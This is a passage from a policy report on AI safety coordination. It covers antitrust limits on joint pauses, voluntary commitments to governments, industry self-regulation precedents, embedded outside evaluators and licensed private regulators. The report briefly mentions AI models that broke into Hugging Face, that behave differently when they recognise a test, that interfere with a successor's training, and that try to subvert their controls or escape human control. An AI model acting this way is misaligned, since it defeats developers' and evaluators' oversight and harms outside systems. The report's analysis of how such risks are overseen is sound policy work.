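Supporters of an exemption argue that only a change in the law can give developers enough certainty. Federal agencies can promise not to sue, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, such as those in *Buist*, still could. Congress could remove more of the legal risk with a statute protecting a defined kind of safety agreement. Felstead thinks lawmakers could adapt existing frameworks for information sharing and joint research. Even a federal statute would not protect the companies from competition authorities abroad, which matters if a pause has to include developers in several countries.

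Congress could also require developers to stop when a model reaches a specified level of danger. The antitrust problem would then largely disappear because developers would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement. Felstead considers action by Congress the cleanest solution, but in June he thought it the least likely in the near term.

*AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports the views of a panel of antitrust experts organised by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The most common view was that no exemption is needed but guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The agencies could publish general guidelines, or respond to a particular plan with a business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC. One panellist argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can amend a statute, which is useful when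 the technology changes quickly. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition.

By June, the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a joint public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead reports that several respondents asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. He wants any new guidelines to specify when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. The panellists were still asking for guidance in November, so the agencies had apparently not settled the question for AI developers.

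Other panellists think existing law is good enough because courts can already distinguish genuine safety work from a restriction on competition, and a special exception for AI would only complicate the law. One accepted that legal uncertainty may deter some useful cooperation but considered this acceptable, and suggested using a standards body instead. Another wanted government to regulate frontier models directly because developers had shown they lack the incentives to protect the public.

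The case for relying on existing law is fairly strong for shared testing and research. It is weaker for a joint pause, because a court that follows *Professional Engineers* might refuse to consider the safety benefits. One panellist objected to weighing safety against competition at all, arguing that this is beyond the agencies' remit and expertise, and that accepting one benefit unrelated to competition could lead to accepting many other social and economic aims.

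Sharing information can also create legal risk. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argues that a private alliance of technology companies formed to guard against AI dangers could breach Section 1. Its members would exchange sensitive information and best practices without government oversight. Developers could reduce this risk by sharing details of a dangerous capability without discussing prices, customers or launch dates.

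The harshest critics doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" but leaves room for properly structured safety talks. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

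A joint slowdown could benefit the leading developers. If every developer slows by the same amount, the company in front keeps its lead and can spend less to maintain it, while customers may pay the same price for products that improve more slowly. But if only the leaders slow down, developers outside the agreement can catch up, so the agreement gives its members little lasting protection. It protects them much better if they also obtain rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, or use their meetings to coordinate prices.

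Felstead supports a narrow legal route for safety agreements but shares the worry that companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion. Regulators could reduce that danger by setting conditions, such as limiting each pause to a named capability, setting an end date and requiring the companies to keep records of every meeting.

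## Voluntary commitments made to governments

Developers that make promises to a government don't need a contract with their rivals. This lowers the antitrust risk, although a court could still treat matching promises as an agreement among the companies. US administrations collected such promises in 2023 and 2026, and Britain and South Korea did so together in 2024.

### What each side gets

A government can obtain voluntary commitments within weeks, while a statute may take years or never pass. Officials can announce that they are dealing with a danger, and they learn about the technology from the companies that build it. Companies gain recognition as responsible developers, access to the people who may later write the rules, and often a period without regulation.

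*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the companies that made the 2023 commitments intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. In 2026, the Trump administration presented cooperation more as an alternative to regulation. When six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local opposition (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead,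 project optimism and police yourselves."

Companies that break such promises risk their reputations and make legislation more likely. A rough calculation shows how these pressures combine. Suppose that keeping a promise costs a company *k*, and that outsiders would discover a breach with probability *q*. Discovery would cost the company *R* in lost reputation and would raise the probability of a new law by *t*. That law would cost the company *L*. A company that cares only about these costs keeps its promise if

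*k* < *q*(*R* + *tL*)

With *k* = 10, *R* = 20, *t* = 0.2 and *L* = 100, a company caught breaking its promise loses 40, so it keeps the promise if the chance of being caught is above one quarter. If the government has ruled out legislation whatever happens, *t* is zero and the company loses only 20, so the chance must be above one half. A government that offers freedom from regulation therefore gives up some leverage, unless companies believe it would withdraw the offer.

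The threat of a law also works less well on a group than on a single company. A new law would apply to every signatory, so the company that provoked it would bear only part of the burden.

US law provides one indirect means of enforcement. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a false public statement about safety could qualify. But the statement would have to be specific enough to be shown false, which would be difficult with a promise to "prioritise research" on a risk.

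### Three rounds of promises

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | The Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven US companies in July and eight more companies in September; Apple joined in 2024 | 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, later 20 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Main promises | Test models before release, protect model weights, share information on risks, label AI-generated content, report capabilities and limits | Publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk; don't develop or deploy a model that can't be kept below them | Technical safety controls, an internal monitoring team, an external auditor, review by an independent board committee |
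| Deadlines | None | Framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None at first; in December, the companies agreed to dates at the end of December and January |
| Penalties | None | None | None |

The 2023 promises were broad but applied to few models. The July text covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company slightly behind the leader could release a new model that the promises did not cover. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to the most advanced model each company had produced itself. The new threshold suited companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which were not competing to build the most capable general model.

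At Seoul, companies made a more demanding promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks below their thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, so a company could keep the promise by setting them high. The Seoul group was also the most international of the three, and included the Chinese developers Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, but not DeepSeek.

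The Accord has only US signatories. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed earlier commitments in 2023 and 2024, did not sign it, so it leaves out two important suppliers of computing power that are also possible competitors.

The Accord's four commitments are meant to work as layers. A company sets technical controls on its most advanced models, including protections against the models gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team monitors the models, an outside auditor checks the company's work, and a committee of independent directors reviews whether the company is complying. The commitments concern supervision, and none requires slower development, although Amodei had called for it 17 days earlier and the heads of three other signatories had agreed with him.

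*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the Accord leaves room for later federal legislation. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord At The White House?* (Kanchwala, 2026) confirms that the "morally binding" Accord creates no legally binding rules.

In early December, the signatories met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed to the Accord's first deadlines. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

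- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These dates make compliance with the Accord easier to check, for example by seeing whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But a company can meet most of the deadlines by setting up arrangements that may not make its models safer. The standards due in January are the company's own, and the Accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it a narrow task and still be on schedule.

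Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. One of its vice chairs is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025. Ferguson's involvement may reassure companies that the administration doesn't regard their meetings as a conspiracy, but it doesn't protect them from private plaintiffs such as the subscribers in *Buist*.

### Letting governments test models before release

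Developers have also promised governments early access to their models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that developers wanted to know more about which tests Britain's AI Safety Institute would run, how long they would take and how the institute would report its findings. In April, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute access to models before release.

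More specific agreements worked better. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes could share their findings with the developers but could not stop a release.

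Such tests let officials apply their classified knowledge of weapons, and they let the developer learn about a flaw before its customers do. The main drawback for the developer is delay. Officials who have a model for two weeks may find obvious problems but miss those that only appear after long use, while a three-month test may cause the developer to lose its lead over competitors.

Further agreements on government testing before release followed in May 2026. A framework for reviewing models came in August, but the government did not publish it, and smaller developers complained. The government has good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to pass them. It has less reason to hide which models need a review, how long a review takes and what happens if a model does badly. Large developers that already work with government testers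 can learn these things informally, but a small company can't plan a release around rules it hasn't seen. The small company may also lose sales if customers come to expect a government review and its model hasn't had one.

### How well companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most systematic study of the 2023 commitments. It divides the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scores 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

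These scores measure public evidence of compliance, which can differ greatly from actual compliance. A company that publishes a detailed security policy its staff ignore would score higher than one that guards its weights extremely well but publishes nothing about it. The gap between disclosure and conduct is probably widest for security, because describing a defence in detail can help an attacker. Some of the 11 companies that scored zero may have had good security that outsiders could not see.

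A high score doesn't show that the commitments changed what companies did. Companies already had commercial reasons to test their products and report their capabilities, and OpenAI published system cards before it signed. To measure the effect of the commitments, researchers would need to know what companies would have done without them. They could estimate this by comparing signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, but almost every large US developer signed.

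One of the Seoul commitments, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, Stelling, Murray and colleagues found frameworks from 12 companies, although 20 had signed. Punctuality also varied. xAI released a draft in time for the Paris summit and said it would publish a revised version within three months, but took about six.

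Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company could reach 52% by combining the best practices already in the 12 frameworks, which suggests that companies could make up much of the shortfall without new research. Companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

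A low score on this test suggests that signatories could meet the main deadline with a document that would look weak in aviation or nuclear power. It doesn't prove that a company broke its commitment, because the criteria go beyond the Seoul text, which called for thresholds but allowed companies to define them in words.

Even when the facts are known, people can disagree about whether a company has broken a vague promise. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first report on the model's safety about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was honouring them. The commitments require "public transparency" on how companies carry them out, but they set no deadline for reporting on each model.

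Outsiders can therefore use public evidence to identify missing documents and late reports, and sometimes false claims, especially after an accident or a leak. It is much harder for them to establish whether tests were thorough, whether managers listened to the results, or whether a company abandoned a dangerous project that nobody else knew about. Abandoning such a project would be the best evidence that the Seoul promise works, but a company has little reason to publicise it.

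### The chemical industry's promises

Other industries have relied on voluntary safety promises for decades, so researchers can study the results of these promises as well as their wording. In the United States, the chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after the Bhopal disaster, and made participation a condition of membership. Companies agreed to follow codes covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and transport. During the 1990s, they mostly assessed their own compliance, and the association set no explicit penalties for falling short.

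*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's participants with non-participants over several years. It used a government register of toxic emissions from individual plants, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Both groups were becoming cleaner, but participants improved more slowly.

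Part of the explanation may be which companies joined. King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to take part. These companies had the most to gain from a good label, and because there were no inspections, they could get it without paying to earn it. Selection is not a full explanation, because heavily polluting plants often still have cheap improvements to make and might be expected to improve faster.

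Later findings were more mixed. In a 2013 study of plants between 1988 and 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In another study that year, they found that participation reduced accidents. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on neighbours. If that difference explains the results, voluntary programmes help most where companies already bear much of the harm from their own failures.

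Customers similarly punish AI developers for unreliable products but seldom reward them for testing whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. Given the chemical industry's record, unenforced promises about such tests deserve little confidence.

### The nuclear operators' institute

US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO sets standards for running plants and inspects every commercial reactor site in the country roughly once every two years. The inspection teams combine INPO's staff with experienced engineers from other companies, who can recognise bad practice even when a plant's manual is well written.

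INPO rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the ratings, but it discloses them to the industry's chief executives when they meet, so an executive with a poorly rated plant has to face the others. Poor ratings also raise insurance costs, because the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, operators believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so each had a strong interest in how well the others ran their plants.

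Even in the nuclear industry, peer pressure was not always enough without a regulator that could close a plant. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years while its owner did too little. In March 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives left.

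Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the years after INPO's founding, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Every operator belonged, so there were no non-members for comparison, and the regulator was also tightening its rules. The evidence that INPO helped is mainly the detail of how its inspections changed plants, which is weaker evidence than King and Lenox had for their more negative finding.

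### What the Accord has in common with them

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Mostly the company itself | Inspectors from INPO and other operators | An auditor that each company hires |
| Common standard | Yes, in general codes | Yes, in detail | Each company sets its own minimum standards |
| Cost of a poor result | No explicit penalty | Embarrassment before peers and higher insurance premiums | None announced |
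| Coverage | Members of the trade association | Every US operator | Six US companies |
| Regulator with power to stop operations | Yes, but not as part of the programme | Yes, and operators know it may step in | No federal regulator with comparable power |

The Accord goes further than Responsible Care did in its early years because it requires an outside check. In other respects it is weaker than both older schemes. Responsible Care's members shared a set of codes, but six AI companies with different internal standards could all pass an audit while behaving very differently. The value of the audits will also depend on who pays the auditors and what the auditors are allowed to see.

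AI developers also have different incentives from INPO's founders. Most US electricity companies in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could share what they knew without losing customers to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and either might gain from the other's accident. But competition doesn't necessarily ruin a safety scheme. When some states opened their electricity markets, many reactors passed to companies that sold power competitively. Catherine Hausman found in a 2014 study that safety at these plants did not get worse and improved on some measures. Reactors earn nothing while they are shut down, so competition gave owners another reason to prevent faults.

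Nuclear operators see an accident at one company as a threat to them all, but it is less certain that AI companies do. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the chief executives of several rivals called for the whole industry to slow down, which suggests that they saw a shared danger. But no government shut down a developer or imposed a general halt. Until an accident at one AI company seriously threatens the business of the others, they have less reason than nuclear operators to police each other.

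A group could impose a penalty like the nuclear insurer's only if it could raise the price careless members pay for something every developer needs. Computing power is the obvious candidate. But cloud companies that agreed to charge a developer more after a bad audit could face an antitrust case, and two of the largest, Amazon and Microsoft, have not signed the Accord.

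## Outside evaluators and the checking of promises

Penalties for careless developers and agreements to slow development both work only if someone can check what developers are doing. When Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run in November, rivals had little evidence beyond the company's own statement. Training takes place inside data centres, and the resulting model may not be released for months. Amodei therefore calls outside evaluators working inside each company the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable.

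An evaluator's approval helps only if the evaluator would have refused it to a company that was cheating. Suppose a developer will hold back if it is more than 50% sure that its rival is holding back too. It starts out 40% sure, and then an evaluator reports that the rival is keeping its promise. If the evaluator approves every company that keeps its promise and one in ten that break it, the developer's confidence rises to 87%:

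0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.87

If the evaluator approves nine in ten promise-breakers, the developer's confidence rises only to 43%, and it doesn't change its behavior. An evaluator this lenient doesn't help companies coordinate, even if it is right about every honest company it approves.

The promise also has to be definite enough to check. An evaluator with access to a company's computing records could confirm that a training run did not start before January, but would find it much harder to confirm that the risk from the company's models is low. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that most of what companies currently say about losing control of AI is too general to verify or disprove. She thinks outsiders should mainly produce new evidence, much as scientists do, because nobody has settled how to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human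 control.

### What outsiders can see

| Method | What outsiders examine | What they can establish | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | The model's behaviour shortly before release | Whether it can do dangerous things and how well its safeguards resist attack | Earlier versions, use inside the company, and behaviour that changes when the model recognises a test |
| Auditing a company's processes | Policies, records and the reasoning behind decisions | Whether the company follows its own rules and has evidence for what it says | Problems that nobody recorded, and rules that are too weak to begin with |
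| Embedding evaluators | Internal models, training and daily practice, over weeks or months | How practice differs from policy, often while there is still time to change it | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Apollo had a stake in the paper's conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator at the time, but the timing of the breach supports that conclusion.

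Auditors can find mistakes that no test of a model would reveal. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

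### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

By early December 2026, two frontier developers had announced programmes to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic gave the six-person team company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm.

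Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of these organisations have published details of their terms, which are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
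| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risk assessments, including the speed of AI research | Whether models try to subvert their own controls or their successors' | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Employee-like | Scoped, across training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did | Apollo can explain the limits on its work | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models it uses only internally |

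Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that the evaluator's access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce's staff can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, but Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

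The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit for anyone interested in pacing, because a developer's strongest models are often unreleased. Transluce's staff will see at least one such model. If they find that it behaves badly, the committee will know, but rivals and the public will not.

Access to staff is also disputed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. These limits could hide a good deal from evaluators, because employees know which questions an outsider has failed to ask.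 OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls all four organisations good choices and the work valuable, but thinks the pilot falls well short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. OpenAI copied a rival's practice within weeks but in a weaker form, which makes this a limited race to the top.

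### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks. The examiners read internal documents, question managers and follow each bank's decisions from month to month, much as METR's team might at Anthropic.

Bank supervisors have legal powers that embedded evaluators lack. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors or refuse them documents, and their agency can order it to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. An embedded evaluator can write a critical report, complain to the board, or leave and explain why. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Amodei's plan would partly address this objection,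 since he also wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Until they do, the comparison with bank supervisors fits the evaluators' position inside the company better than it fits their powers.

Supervisors don't always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its staff had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. Bank supervisors also keep most of their findings secret, so the public has to rely on their authority. AI evaluators have no authority, so they have to persuade people with what they publish.

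### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside evaluators can sometimes publish very little, as METR's work on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows. The report covers models up to mid-July. In a long section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that known misalignment would do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic published a redacted version and gave METR the internal one.

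Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on that internal report alone. They began before the embedded programme and did not have the access it provided, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

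The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low. They reached this view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training, so it becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

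The public could not check all of this. Some examples appeared only in the internal version, and they led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn readers of the public version about this, but those readers have to take the warning on trust. They also cannot tell whether the unused veto made the reviewers write more cautiously.

Two weeks later, METR published two assessments under better terms. It had extensive access to internal data and could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In the other assessment, the study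 of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

The November team saw far more than the one document the October reviewers saw, but it had to leave out most of its best evidence, while the October reviewers could publish everything they wrote. Anthropic's wish to keep that evidence from rivals also makes sense under a policy of pacing, because if evidence shows that a company has found a faster way to do research, rivals may learn from it how to do the same.

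Secrecy hinders coordination as well as public trust. Cotra, giving her own views rather than METR's, argues that developers learn about each other's safety practices mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Published evidence also lets outside scientists judge an evaluator's work and help set standards. A second evaluator, chosen by someone else, could partly make up for secrecy by examining the unredacted evidence and publishing whether it agrees with the first. Readers would still have to trust someone, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement.

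### Who pays, who chooses and who can end the work

In most kinds of auditing, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

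AI evaluators have dealt better with the problem of developers paying them than with the problem of developers choosing them. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace. METR raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can do without fees from developers. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's independence is less clear because it has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to sell services based on Claude, though this is a small part of Accenture's very large business.

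OpenAI still has a say in who investigates it. Each member of Transluce's team needs its approval, and it can screen them on the reasonable grounds of security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

The need for access can also influence an evaluator that takes no money, because without access it has no work to publish. When METR assessed the AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any of the four companies could withdraw partway through. A company that expects a bad result has the most reason to withdraw. Publishing the names of companies that withdraw would discourage this, but only a legal duty to stay would prevent it.

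Evaluators' social ties to AI companies are harder to regulate than their financial ties. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Such strict rules would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, since the field is small. OpenAI's programme instead includes disclosure of conflicts and "cool off" periods.

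The same shortage means a few organisations do much of the evaluation. Between March and early November 2026, METR listed six assessments of Anthropic's models, reports or systems and two of OpenAI's, and now has roles inside both companies. One misjudgement by METR could therefore affect what the public believes about two of the leading developers. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in August and believes neither exposed sensitive information.

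Commercial auditors would like to fill the gap. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) points out that the White House Accord calls for outside assessment without defining who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two signatories could therefore meet the end-of-December audit deadline with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from such rules. That interest might affect her proposal, though her description of the Accord's omissions doesn't depend on it. A strict accreditation rule could favour established audit firms over research groups such as METR, which know more about how models behave but less about formal auditing. Desai accepts that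 both kinds of expertise are necessary.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the information they had allegedly shared had gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

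OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term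 interests. In their letter, the researchers warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the policies and the messages. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a confidentiality rule while doing what they thought the investigation needed. Whatever the facts, an employee who reads about the case may hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. Clear written protection for such conversations would help more than general assurances, because employees would know in advance what they may say.

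### Licensed private regulators

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in 2019 that governments should create a market in regulation. Clark then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, and Hadfield is a legal scholar who also wrote about cooperation between developers with Askell. They thought that governments lacked the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, but that companies should not regulate themselves. Their scheme for "regulatory markets" divides the work as follows:

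1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of a certain kind of accident.
2. Private organisations apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve those results.
3. The law requires each developer to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but lets it choose which one.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, inspects the developer and enforces compliance.
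5. The government checks the regulators' results, and suspends or revokes the licences of those that fail.

A developer could then change its regulator but would still need one, which would reduce its power to end an awkward investigation. Competition should also push regulators to invent better and cheaper tests, and their fees could attract more people to the work.

The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator, as bond issuers could choose among credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Agencies that depended on issuers' fees gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. To prevent this, in Clark and Hadfield's fifth step the government would set a minimum standard that every regulator must achieve and revoke the licence of any that falls short. Regulators could then compete on cost and method but would gain little by being lax.

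Paying the regulators well is not enough to make this work. In a 2023 paper modelling such markets, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han warned against paying regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Companies would adjust their conduct to how closely regulators were looking, and regulators would have little reason to develop better methods. The researchers recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

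Later proposals for "independent verification organisations" keep the licences but usually reward developers for joining instead of requiring it. The 2025 version of SB 813, a California bill, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This reward makes a lenient verifier more harmful, because a careless developer could be certified and so gain some protection from lawsuits by the people it injures.

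Both versions need a government that can recognise a bad regulator. Officials can compare accident rates for frequent failures, such as errors in medical advice, but a lax regulator can have a perfect record for years if the risk is a catastrophe that may happen once or never. To detect this, officials would have to recheck a random sample of each regulator's work, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or plant known faults to see whether the regulator finds them. That takes fewer experts than regulating every developer directly, but those experts would need to be as skilled as the people they are checking.

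## From voluntary practice to codes, standards and law

Legislators who write rules for frontier AI tend to borrow from what companies already do. Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing safety frameworks in 2023. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks, and the EU and California soon made them a legal duty. A company that departs from a voluntary framework answers only to its staff, customers and critics, but once the framework is a legal duty, a regulator or prosecutor can seek a fine.

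The EU prescribes much of what a framework must contain. California mostly requires a company to publish one and keep to it.

### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their weights. The Act leaves most of the detail on how to do this to a code of practice.

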